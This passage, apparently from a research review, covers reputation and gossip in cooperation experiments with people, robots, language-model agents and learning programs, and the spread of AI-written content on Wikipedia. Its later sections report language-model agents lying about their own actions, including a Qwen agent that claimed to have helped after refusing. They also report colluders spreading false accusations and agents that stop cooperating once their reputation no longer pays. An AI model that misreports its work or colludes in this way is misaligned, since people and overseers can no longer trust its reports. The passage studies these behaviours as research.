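Some of the lies did little harm. Peters and Fonseca distinguish exaggerations, which make a good agent look better or a bad one look worse, from misrepresentations, which make a good agent look bad or a bad one look good. Exaggerations helped investors reward good agents and avoid bad ones about as well as the truth did. In a model with only two labels, "good" and "bad", exaggerations would not count as errors. Misrepresentations reduced the earnings of good agents and helped bad ones, and investors told more of them to the competing team.

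An investor in that contest wanted to harm the person who received the report, but reviewers on a website may want to harm the person they are reviewing. Samu, Számadó and Takács (2020), in *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation*, created this kind of rivalry among 160 people in Budapest. Groups of 20 played a two-person game in which both players earned 1,500 forints if they cooperated and 500 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 2,500 and the other earned nothing.

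From round 6, participants could send each other a happy, neutral or sad face about anyone in the group. They also gave everyone else a private score from 0 to 100. In the "scarce" treatments, each person had only 950 points to divide among the other 19. In the "paid" treatments, a participant's payment changed by 20 forints for each point their average score differed from 50.

| Scores | Effect on payment | Cooperation in rounds 1–5 | Cooperation in round 6 |
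|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | None | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| Unlimited | Paid | 29.1% | 33.8% |
| Scarce | None | 21.6% | 28.4% |
| Scarce | Paid | 21.1% | 32.9% |

Only the increase in the last row was statistically significant. Cooperation in every treatment later fell back to its starting level or below, so the paper's title overstates the result. When scores were scarce and earned money, participants also sent more negative gossip about people with high scores. They had a motive, because points that others took from a rival could go to them.

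Samu and Takács made the rivalry more direct in their 2021 experiment with 234 students. Each participant had five rivals and earned more by having a higher average score than those rivals. A one-point lead was worth 20 forints under strong competition and 2 under weak competition. Gossip about rivals was more negative than gossip about others, but strong competition also made people cooperate more (43.7% on average, compared with 31.7%). A public leaderboard might likewise encourage people to contribute more while giving them a reason to disparage their competitors.

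When participants could ask a second person about the same target, the bias against rivals disappeared only if competition was weak. Participants who could cross-check also cooperated less (30.9%, compared with 41.8% in the control condition). They often received conflicting reports and seem to have become more cautious. Participants gave little credit to negative reports from senders they distrusted, and they gave lower scores to people who could have gossiped but stayed silent. People may therefore penalize unreliable and unhelpful reporters even without a formal system.

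In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, Giardini, Vilone and colleagues (2021) asked whether people who contribute more also gossip more honestly. "Competitive altruism" means trying to appear more generous than others to attract partners. The 160 participants played two blocks of ten rounds in groups of four. In each round, they could contribute up to 50 points to a pool that the experimenters multiplied by 1.5. After each block, they had five minutes to send messages about who cooperated. Two randomly chosen leaders then picked members for a final game. In the competitive treatment, only the group that contributed more received payment for that game.

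Participants contributed more in the competitive treatment, and high contributors there sent a larger share of truthful messages. But the link between generosity and honesty was weak. Across both treatments, contributing ten more points was associated with a share of truthful messages about four percentage points higher, and contributions explained only about 6% of the variation in that share. A site that lets its best contributors judge others should therefore check their judgments separately.

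Giardini and colleagues conclude that being able to choose partners makes gossip more honest, but their experiment compared stronger with weaker competition, and leaders chose partners in both treatments. Among messages that began "I know that", 63.7% were truthful under stronger competition and 60.7% under weaker competition, a small difference.

Senders also tended to distance themselves from their lies. Messages that began "Someone told me that" were false 39% of the time, compared with 22% of those that began "I know that". But another 16% of the "I know that" messages concerned people the sender had never played with. A site could ask reviewers whether they tested an answer themselves, though some would probably say yes even if they hadn't.

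*Nasty and Noble Notes* tied some gossipers' earnings to those of the person they described (the target) or the person they informed (the receiver). One of its studies had 378 participants, divided equally among gossipers, receivers and targets. The paper concludes that these ties lead people to gossip in self-serving ways, as Wu and colleagues' model of a gossiper's stakes would predict.

### Do people excuse a justified refusal?

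Under the leading eight norms, but not under image scoring, a good donor can refuse to help a bad recipient without harming their own reputation. To see which rule people follow, Milinski and colleagues in 2001 formed 23 groups, each with six ordinary participants and one player secretly instructed never to help.

According to Milinski, participants penalized donors who refused the uncooperative player almost as often as image scoring predicted, and much more often than simple standing predicted. Donors seemed to expect this penalty, because they made up for refusing that player by refusing others less often. Giving groups more information about past decisions made no obvious difference, though everyone had already watched every interaction.

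Milinski suggests that standing demands too much information. To know whether a refusal was justified, an observer has to know whether the recipient's own earlier refusals were justified, and so on back through the history. By contrast, a person with a net score of +15 still has a positive score if the observer missed a few interactions.

Later studies found that people were more willing to excuse refusals to help. *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation* reports that participants helped people who had helped before, regardless of whom they had helped. They considered the earlier recipient mainly when the person had refused. This uses information efficiently, since context matters most when someone appears to have behaved badly.

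Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, asked whether a good donor stays good after a justified refusal, a question left open by the neutral ratings in Yamamoto's earlier experiment. They gave each participant one of 18 written scenarios that varied the donor's action and whether each person's reputation was good, neutral or bad. Helping raised the donor's reputation by one level, and refusing usually lowered it by one. Refusing a bad recipient left it unchanged, so a good donor stayed good.

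The researchers then put this rule into a model with a shared record, where b was three times c. The model included occasional mistakes and a few newcomers who played at random. Players who helped anyone with a good or neutral reputation eventually made up most of the population, and cooperation came close to 100%.

How people judge others could also depend on whether they belong to the same group. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, proposed that people save effort by considering the recipient's reputation mainly within their own group. They sorted 604 Japanese participants into two groups by their taste in paintings and asked them to rate donors from 0 to 100 in 16 scenarios. Donors who refused to help a recipient with a good reputation scored about 16 points lower than those who refused to help one with a bad reputation. This gap did not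 clearly depend on group membership. For donors who helped, however, the recipient's reputation affected the score by about six points more when everyone in the scenario belonged to the participant's own group than when everyone belonged to the other group.

When asked whom they would give money to, participants contradicted these ratings. They were more willing to give to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one. The question was hypothetical, and Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation for the result, but it is still a reason not to assume that people will act on the ratings they give.

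The results seem to vary with how much participants had to keep track of. People partly excuse a justified refusal in written scenarios, which state the recipient's reputation, but excuse it much less in live games. Samu and colleagues found that the recipient's reputation had little effect on how participants scored a donor in a game where they had to follow 19 people known only by number. Tateishi and Imada suggest that mental effort may explain why their results differ from those of 2001, but none of these studies varied it directly.

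If that explanation is right, a platform can help by showing the context of a refusal. For example, when a maintainer rejects a contribution, the site could show the reason and the contributor's record beside the decision. Observers who see only the rejection are more likely to hold it against the maintainer.

### Artificial partners

People also use reputation when their partner is a machine. Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, tested this with 131 children aged eight to ten and analyzed data from 116 of them. Each child watched a robot play a game with another child, who had secretly been told to cooperate. The robot cooperated in half of the cases and kept its toy bricks in the other half. The child who had watched then played with the robot.

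In one experiment, children played a game with a robot in which each player could either keep their three bricks or put them into the game. If both put their bricks in, each ended up with five, but a player who did so alone lost all three. After seeing the robot cooperate, 81% of the children cooperated with it, compared with 36% after seeing it refuse.

Neto and colleagues interpret this as indirect reciprocity, but the children may just have been predicting what the robot would do. Cooperating gives a higher average return whenever the robot is more than 60% likely to cooperate, because 60% of five is three. In the donation game, by contrast, a donor does better in the moment by refusing, whatever the recipient is like. The experiment shows that children use a robot's record to decide whether to trust it, but not that they would give something up to reward it. It also had no human partner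 for comparison.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) studied mixed groups and found that the group's behavior predicted cooperation, while labels identifying partners as human or AI did not. Participants received only anonymous, combined feedback, so they could not track any one partner's behavior. Neither study tested whether people gossip honestly about AI agents.

Neto and colleagues also simulated learning programs that met players who behaved like the children. Two of the three programs learned to cooperate with the bonus used in the experiment, while the third needed a larger one. One of the successful programs mostly repeated whatever had worked best and occasionally tried something else. It learned to cooperate if about 60% or more of the players rewarded cooperation, almost regardless of how they responded to refusals.

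Such a program would probably have more trouble in the donation game. If it tried refusing just after it had helped someone, it would save the cost of helping while others still rewarded it for its earlier help. It would then overestimate the benefit of refusing, unless it could connect the later loss of help to that refusal.

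## Experiments with language-model agents

The programs that Neto and colleagues simulated can learn only by trial and error that refusing to help now means getting less help later. A language model can read the rules of a game and reason about them before playing. It also has habits of judgment from its training data, which may or may not match a norm that sustains cooperation. Researchers have tested language models as judges of others' conduct, as gossips, and as contributors who could lie about what they had done.

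### Models as judges

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, worked out which assessment rule each of 21 models follows. They generated 43,200 short scenarios in which a donor either helps or refuses to help a recipient. Each scenario includes the model's previous opinion of the recipient, good or bad, and the model is then asked for a one-word opinion of the donor. A model's rule consists of its share of "good" answers in each of four cases (helping or refusing to help a good or bad recipient). The table gives the results for eight models.

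| Model | Donor helps a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 96% | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 20% | 69% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 84% | 3% | 68% |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 72% | 0% | 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 62% | 3% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 46% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 27% | 2% | 83% |
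| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 85% | 84% |

The models largely agreed about how donors should treat good recipients, except for Llama 2 7B, which approved of nearly everyone. They disagreed about bad recipients, where the four common norms also differ. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgments were close to image scoring, and Llama 3.3 70B's were close to stern judging. Most of the others fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer or larger versions of a model tended to be closer to simple standing.

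The same model could also give different verdicts on the same conduct. Changing the gender or apparent region of the names shifted the average verdict by up to almost 10%. Models were more likely to approve when a woman refused a man than when a man refused a woman. Context had a larger effect, with models almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient when the scenario described a concrete need and spelled out what each side stood to gain or lose than when the scenario was vague. A site that used such a model to rate its members could therefore treat two people differently because of how their cases were described.

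Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 frequently declined to judge, especially when the donor had refused to help, and Pires and colleagues left these responses out. The rules they report for these two models therefore describe only the cases in which the models gave a verdict.

Pires and colleagues tested each rule in an evolutionary simulation. Each of the 100 players either always helped, always refused or discriminated by reputation, and players tended to copy those who earned more. All players adopted the verdicts of the same model. With a shared record, b five times c and error rates of 1%, people helped in about 96% of meetings under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Most of the models' rules produced rates between 50% and 75%, and only the rule from Llama 3.3 70B came close to the maximum.

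The stability condition for a shared record helps explain this ranking. Donors benefit from refusing bad recipients only if helping them does little to improve the donor's reputation. With these payoffs and error rates, helping a bad recipient must raise the donor's chance of a good label by less than about 21 percentage points compared with refusing. Under GPT-4o's rule it raises the chance by 31 points, so a donor does better by helping free riders too. By this calculation, only the rules from Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave donors a reason both to help good recipients and to refuse bad ones. Grok 2's rule exceeded the limit by about a point but still produced a high level of cooperation in the simulation.

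The ranking of the rules changed when records were private. Llama 3.3 70B's rule, the best with a shared record, led to almost no cooperation, as earlier models of stern judging would predict. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule produced moderate cooperation with both shared and private records, because judges who look only at the donor's action don't need to agree about the recipient. Giving everyone the same AI adviser would not prevent disagreement, because users who tell it different opinions of a recipient may get different verdicts on the donor.

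Pires and colleagues tried four extra instructions on four models and found that prompts changed the models' rules for judging donors, though not always usefully. In one instruction, they told the models that the verdict could affect other people's willingness to help and that the goal was to maximize cooperation. Gemini 1.5 Pro then approved of helping bad recipients 87% of the time instead of 62%, and of refusing them 44% of the time instead of 70%. Under these rules, helping a free rider would improve a donor's chance of a good label by 43 percentage points, about twice the limit. An instruction to promote cooperation would therefore have removed the donor's reason to refuse free riders, at least with a shared record. They did not simulate cooperation under the altered rules.

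Another instruction asked models to consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged as they did. With this instruction, Llama 3.1 8B approved of only 2% of donors who helped good recipients, down from 85%. Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed under any of the instructions. Wei and colleagues gave newer models prompts explaining that withholding help can be justified, and these shifted verdicts in a more useful direction. A site is therefore likely to do better if it states the rule it wants a model to apply than if it states a goal and lets the model choose the rule.

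The simulation assumes that people fully accept a model's verdict, an assumption Pires and colleagues did not test. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The large differences between versions of the same model will probably matter for longer, because an update could change a community's norm without anyone deciding to change it.

### Public gossip among self-interested agents

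In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents can maintain cooperation through gossip alone. Their system, ALIGN, has nine agents play a donation game in which helping takes 1 from the donor and gives the recipient 5. No two agents meet more than once, so a recipient can never repay the donor directly. Each agent is told to maximize its own long-term payoff, and its instructions don't mention cooperating or keeping a good reputation.

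After each meeting, the recipient posts a message of up to 150 words about the donor. All agents can read the message, which must take one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Agents in the baseline condition play the same game without messages. Zhu and colleagues also tried a version with a known final round, in which a purely self-interested agent has no reason to help. In two further versions, recipients could post only a 1 or a 0. The researchers told agents in one of these versions that 1 meant approval, and left agents in the other to work out the meaning themselves.

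The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs. All nine agents in a run used the same model. Zhu and colleagues classify the first four models as chat models and the last four as reasoning models.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known final round | 1 or 0, meaning explained | 1 or 0, meaning not explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% | 87% |
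| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 47% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 81% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 99% | 20% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 56% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 36% | 19% |

Gossip raised the average rate of helping from under 6% to 86%. However, the games were very short. Each agent acted as donor only four times in 36 rounds, so no agent had time to build a good reputation and then exploit it. The agents had a reason to care about their reputations to the end because they believed the game would continue indefinitely. Results for the weaker models also varied widely between runs, with standard errors of 22 percentage points for Gemini and 24 for Qwen.

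Chat and reasoning models helped about equally often when gossip made helping worthwhile, averaging 87% and 85%. With a known final round, gossip no longer made helping worthwhile, and the reasoning models almost never helped, while GPT-4o mini helped 96% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 54%. Zhu and colleagues also had agents value each round at a tenth of the one before, so that future help was worth too little to justify helping now. GPT-4o mini still helped every time, while DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning on never did.

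A community therefore can't assume that a capable agent will be helpful by default. If such an agent works out that its reputation will soon lose its value, for example because its operator plans to close the account, it may stop contributing honestly. But the comparison between the two groups is rough. Kimi K2 was in the reasoning group, yet it helped about half the time when it had little to gain in the future. Zhu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning on and off, and the two versions behaved similarly in the donation game.

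The written messages had a smaller advantage than these averages suggest. With a digit whose meaning was agreed, agents helped 77% of the time on average, and the digit worked as well as full messages for both DeepSeek versions, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini. Without an agreed meaning, the average fell to 43%. A shared understanding of the signal mattered most. Agents running on one model probably learned the same associations with praise and criticism in training, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that ALIGN may depend on this. People and agents from several companies may read the same comment differently.

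Other details of the prompts also affected the results. The main version included hints about how to reason through the game, such as checking whether an agent would gain by deviating once. Without these hints, Llama 4 Maverick's rate fell from 94% to 58%, while Gemini's rose from 60% to 91%. When Zhu and colleagues removed the agents' memory of their earlier reflections, Kimi K2 and Qwen stopped helping altogether, while Gemini and Llama helped almost every time. The evidence that gossip can support cooperation looks fairly solid for the stronger models, but the figures for any one weaker model are a poor guide to how it would behave elsewhere.

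ALIGN also worked in a simulated market with six buyers and six sellers. Sellers could save 1 per item by supplying poor quality, and buyers posted public reviews. Sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning enabled supplied high quality 99% of the time with reviews and 11% without. For sellers running on GPT-4o mini, reviews raised the share only from zero to 13%, although that model had been among the most cooperative in the donation game.

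### Who gets to report a refusal

In ALIGN's donation game, the recipient is the only witness, so when a donor refuses to help a free rider, the free rider writes the report. A good norm should excuse such a refusal, but the agent who would have to excuse it has just lost a payoff of 5 because of it.

Zhu and colleagues offer a proof that self-interested agents can sustain cooperation through gossip if they value the next round at least c/b times as much as the present one. In the proof, recipients report every refusal truthfully, and donors refuse anyone with a reported refusal. This rule is image scoring, and it leads to the scoring dilemma. A donor with a clean record who meets a reported free rider does better by helping, because a refusal would go on her own record. The strategy is therefore not an equilibrium as written. A rule like simple standing would fix this, but it would need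 free riders to report justified refusals as acceptable, and they would neither gain nor lose by doing so.

The tests with hostile agents avoid part of this difficulty. One added a "greedy" agent that never helped and never posted messages. The other agents helped it less as reports of its refusals accumulated. But donors could refuse it without risking a bad report because it stayed silent, whereas a real free rider would probably complain.

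In the second, harder test, two colluders praised each other, falsely criticized everyone else and never helped anyone. With most models, ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. According to Zhu and colleagues, capable agents compared the public reports with their own experience. For example, an agent that a colluder has falsely accused can recognize the lie and discount the colluder's other messages. But with only two colluders, ordinary agents still wrote most of the reports, whereas a Sybil attack could let colluders write the majority.

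Most of the agents that gossiped in ALIGN also had nothing to gain from lying, but some lied or made mistakes anyway. One agent running on Qwen received help and then publicly condemned the donor for refusing to give it. Peters and Fonseca found that people lied much more when they belonged to competing teams. ALIGN has no comparable test in which ordinary agents compete with those who read their reports.

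### Repeated meetings and built-in altruists

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which agents meet repeatedly and choose their partners. Twenty GPT-4o mini agents write opinions of each other, with scores from −1 to 1, and update them after each meeting. They also decide whom to stay connected to and whether to gossip. An agent that hears gossip rates its credibility before using it.

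Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in three settings. The first was a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other nothing. In the second, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving program. In the third, an investor gave money to a partner, the money doubled, and the partner could keep to an agreed split or break it. The table gives average cooperation over the last five rounds of five runs.

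| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only two to four points once agents kept their own opinions of each other. This is consistent with ALIGN, where no pair met twice and second-hand reports were the only source of information about a partner. Direct experience may be enough in a small project whose members work together for months, but gossip matters more on a large site where most encounters are between strangers.

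In the prisoner's dilemma, Ren and colleagues instructed half of the agents to be altruistic and cooperative and the other half to be rational and self-interested. Without reputations, cooperation fell to 9% despite the altruistic half. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reputation can keep cooperative agents cooperating than that it can turn a selfish population into a cooperative one. With RepuNet, cooperation also reached 95% for both Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 10% and 25%, respectively, without it.

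About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving setting was positive. Ren and colleagues interpret this as a preference for sharing good news, in contrast to human gossip. But about 85% of the agents were taking part in the program by the end, so accurate gossip would also have been mostly positive. A better test would measure how often agents that had been let down reported it. If the preference is real, a site whose reviews come mainly from AI agents could end up with high ratings that give readers little warning of problems.

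### Agents that learn from rewards

Instead of language models, two studies from 2026 used programs that learn from rewards. They help distinguish what an agent can learn through reputation from what a language model already knows. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) addresses the difficulty of connecting a refusal with the help an agent later loses because of it. An action affects the learner's own payoff only after it changes what one agent reports and, in turn, how others behave.

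Lin and colleagues placed a single learner among opponents with fixed strategies. In the main test, one opponent's generosity depended on both players' reputations, and the other never gave anything. Donors could give any amount from zero to a maximum, and recipients rated them afterwards. Two standard learning methods learned to give almost nothing, whatever the recipient's reputation. A new method, which models the other players and calculates how each action would affect their opinions of the learner and their later treatment of it, received 99% of the reward that full cooperation would have produced.

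That result depended on agents meeting repeatedly. When each pair met only once in each role, the learner's payoff fell to 79% of the full-cooperation level. It still gave different amounts to recipients with different reputations, but it now gave every donor the same rating, which made its ratings useless to other agents, though not dishonest. Rating others accurately had little effect on its own later payoff, so it got almost no feedback from which to learn to do so. Számadó and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from theory, since nothing in the standard model rewards honest reports among strangers.

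In *Gossip Agents*, Yutong Wu (2026) trained whole groups of agents at once and varied how widely they shared opinions. Fifteen agents played a prisoner's dilemma in randomly chosen groups of five, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Without reputations, they learned to defect. With reputations, they cooperated in about 95% of rounds, and it made little difference whether they shared opinions with everyone or only some of the others.

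The high rate of cooperation is less surprising given that Wu added each agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, directly to its reward. Defecting gains an agent exactly 1 per round, whatever its partners do, while moving from the worst reputation to the best was worth 2 per round, even if nobody treated the agent any differently. The experiment therefore shows that agents will work for a good reputation when it is part of their reward, but not that other agents' reactions would be enough to make a good reputation valuable.

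How far opinions spread mattered more in Wu's second game, where ten agents gathered apples that stop growing back once a patch is bare. Agents could also briefly remove each other from the game. Average returns were about 50 without reputations and above 110 with them. Sharing opinions with the whole group gave the highest returns and directed punishment most accurately at agents with bad reputations, but the returns were less equal. Wu suggests that the group may repeatedly remove an agent whose bad reputation everyone knows, leaving it little chance to recover. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the benefit and avoided the inequality. In every version, Wu designed the agents to report their opinions truthfully.

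### Contributors who describe their own work

On most sites, contributors also describe their own work, in edit summaries, cover notes or claims to have tested their code. Zhu and colleagues added similar self-reports to ALIGN by letting donors post their own account of each decision alongside the recipient's report. The table compares the results with those of the original game.

| Model | Helping, recipients report | Helping, donors report too | Donors' reports that were true |
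|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| Kimi K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN still promotes cooperation with most models. The average of 58% is far above the rate without gossip but well below the original 86%, and three models accounted for most of the drop. Llama 4 Maverick helped 15% of the time and told the truth 15% of the time, as it would have if it had always claimed to have helped. The option to lie seems to have made refusing to help more attractive, even though the recipient could publicly contradict the lie.

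One agent running on Qwen refused to help in the first round and claimed that it had helped. Its stated reasoning was that nobody had a record yet, so others would not know whom to believe if its report and the recipient's conflicted. This strategy lowered its payoff in the long run because it had to keep playing under the same name. Someone who can replace their account would avoid most of that loss, and every new account starts without a record, like an agent in the first round.

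The two most honest models reasoned that the recipient's report would expose a lie. Their honesty therefore depended on the recipient knowing at once whether they had helped. A reader who receives a plausible but wrong answer may not discover the error for weeks, if ever. The experiment does not show whether the same models would be honest about work that nobody could easily check.

### Whether cheating could spread between agents

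Agents that read each other's work might copy each other's cheats, such as a trick that makes a faulty program pass its tests. None of the experiments described here isolated this effect. Agents in ALIGN and RepuNet could learn from what others reported, but neither study measured whether seeing another agent get away with a lie made an agent more likely to lie.

Such copying would be a problem for any norm that relies on visible verdicts. In the mathematical models, a bad label lowers the cheater's payoff, so other players who see the result have no reason to copy the cheating. This effect on other players could be weaker among language-model agents. An agent that reads about a rejected cheat also learns how the cheat works, and this might influence it more than the verdict does.

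Openness could then have opposite effects on people and agents. Explaining a rejection may help people accept it, as the experiments on justified refusals suggested. But if the rejected work stays on the same page, agents that read the page for guidance will also see the cheat. A site could show people the full case and show agents only the verdict and the broken rule. Researchers could test this by comparing agents that see the full case with agents that see only the verdict.

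Copying would also weaken the more basic assumption that an agent's past conduct predicts what it will do next. An agent with a clean record from working alone could still start to cheat beside a cheating teammate. A high score from one project would then be poor evidence of how the agent will behave in another, so a community might need to track which agents worked together as well as what each one did.

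The spread of cheating could also undermine peer review among agents. In the models with investigators, honest agents keep checking as long as it benefits them, and exposing a single deceiver doesn't turn them into deceivers. Those models leave out the risk that reading a dishonest submission could lead the reviewer to cheat. If that can happen, an agent that reviews hundreds of submissions a day would be more exposed than an ordinary contributor. One precaution would be to start each review in a fresh session, without earlier submissions in the agent's memory.

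The groups in ALIGN and RepuNet had no human members, and communities that include people might behave differently. People might recognize a cheat and remove it before it spreads, or they might spread it themselves, for instance by giving several agents the same example to follow.

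## What has happened to reputation in working knowledge communities

Since late 2022, people have used chatbots to write for encyclopedias, question-and-answer sites and software projects. These communities have the long-term members and large audiences that the laboratory experiments lacked. But nobody randomly assigned them different rules, and they were also changing for other reasons. Much of the evidence also depends on software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text.

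### How much of the content comes from AI

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links, mostly small businesses and personal pages. It was 11.6% in the most central group, a few hundred sites that include Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia.

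Earlier estimates for individual communities vary widely. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites studies that put the AI share at roughly 40% for Medium and Quora, more than 5% for new English Wikipedia articles and about 2.5% for Reddit posts. Gilbert's *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026) credits volunteer moderators for the low rates on Reddit and Wikipedia. Moderators probably help, but sites also differ in who writes for them and why.

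The Wikipedia estimate dates from 2024. Researchers ran recent articles through two detectors, which they had set to flag only 1% of articles written before GPT-3.5. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, called the numbers valuable evidence but questioned how far anyone could rely on them. One difficulty is that the share of flagged articles differs from the share that AI wrote. If a detector flags a share f of all articles, wrongly flags a share e of human ones and catches a share s of AI ones, the true share is

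(f − e)/(s − e).

With f at 5% and e at 1%, the true share is about 4% if the detector catches every AI article and 8% if it catches half. Detectors miss a lot in some tests. *WETBench* (2025) tested them on tasks that Wikipedia editors might give a chatbot, such as writing or summarizing a paragraph. Detectors trained on labeled examples were right 78% of the time on average, and those without such training were right 58% of the time. Visokay and colleagues correct for false alarms, which they estimate from pages from before 2022, and for misses, which they estimate from labeled test texts.

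A detector can estimate a total reasonably well and still be unreliable on a single page. Pew Research Center compared two versions of the same detector and found that they agreed on 96% of pages. High agreement is easy to reach when both versions classify most pages as human-written, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.61. If both versions flagged equally many pages, these figures imply that each flagged about 5%. They also imply that more than half of the pages flagged by at least one version were not flagged by the other.

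Where AI text is rare, a larger share of accusations are false. The table shows how many flagged texts would be human-written if a detector caught 90% of AI texts.

| Share of texts written by AI | Detector flags 10% of human texts | Detector flags 1% of human texts | Detector flags 0.1% of human texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 17% | 2% |
| 25% | 25% | 3% | 0.3% |

The first column of results roughly describes an experienced human reader. According to Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, research shows that heavy users of language models can tell whether AI wrote an article about 90% of the time. If such a reader judged every new article and AI had written 5% of them, about two in three accusations would be wrong. A community that succeeds in keeping AI text out therefore needs stronger evidence before it blames anyone.

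### Wikipedia

Wikipedia displays no score beside an editor's name. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), the longtime editor Sage Ross explains that editors decided how far to trust someone partly by whether their writing was coherent and showed some familiarity with the subject. Anyone can now produce such writing with a chatbot. Ross adds that people promoting a product or cause once had to work to imitate Wikipedia's neutral tone, but AI has removed this obstacle.

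Volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 to find and repair such text. 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* describes how the founders noticed unnatural writing, reproduced it with ChatGPT and compiled a list of typical phrases. Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder, told IEEE Spectrum in October 2026 that volunteers now also examine edit histories and check whether citations support the claims. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), an account of that interview, includes an example from the project's page. An article about the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real but off-topic German and French sources, and the French one was about a different organism.

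Ross's employer, Wiki Education, has measured how common this problem is. The nonprofit trains students and academics to edit, and it brings in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that staff ran all 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022 through the AI detector Pangram, which flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles by hand. Only 7% had invented sources, but more than two thirds failed verification, meaning that they cited a real and relevant source that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

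Staff reviewed only flagged articles, so the results don't show how often articles by human authors fail the same test. A quick review is not enough to catch such failures, because a plausible sentence with a genuine reference looks like careful work until someone opens the source. Wiki Education believes its staff spent far more time on the cleanup than the editors had spent on writing. This matters because, in the Deceiver's Game, the share of deceivers rises as checking takes more effort. Most of these contributors were probably not trying to deceive anyone, but their articles put the same burden on reviewers.

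English Wikipedia changed its rules on language models in two steps. Willison (2025) quotes a November 2025 guideline against using them to create new articles from scratch. On March 20, 2026, editors accepted a broader ban. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that more and more reports to administrators were about language models and that editors were overwhelmed. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use them to suggest refinements to their own writing, if a person reviews the changes and the model adds no content, and to translate articles from other Wikipedias under separate rules.

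The ban concerns where a text came from, which reviewers usually can't observe, so they enforce it using things they can check. The guideline says that some people write like a chatbot, and it requires evidence beyond style before anyone imposes sanctions. It recommends looking at the editor's recent work and at whether the text complies with Wikipedia's main content policies. 林 explains that a high detector score does not justify the fast-track deletion of an article either.

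Wiki Education has gone further by moving some of the checking to the contributor. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the contributor to quote the source passage that supports each claim. Contributors who can do this may restore the text, so they can recover from a bad label, as under the leading eight norms. The procedure also takes less staff time than searching every source for support that may not be there.

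Based on the earlier trend, Wiki Education had expected about 25% of its participants to add AI text to live articles in the second half of 2025. Only 5% triggered an alert for a live article. This result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because no comparable group went without the new training and alerts. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the share of student text that Pangram flagged, including drafts and exercises, continued to fall and was just above 10% by the middle of the year.

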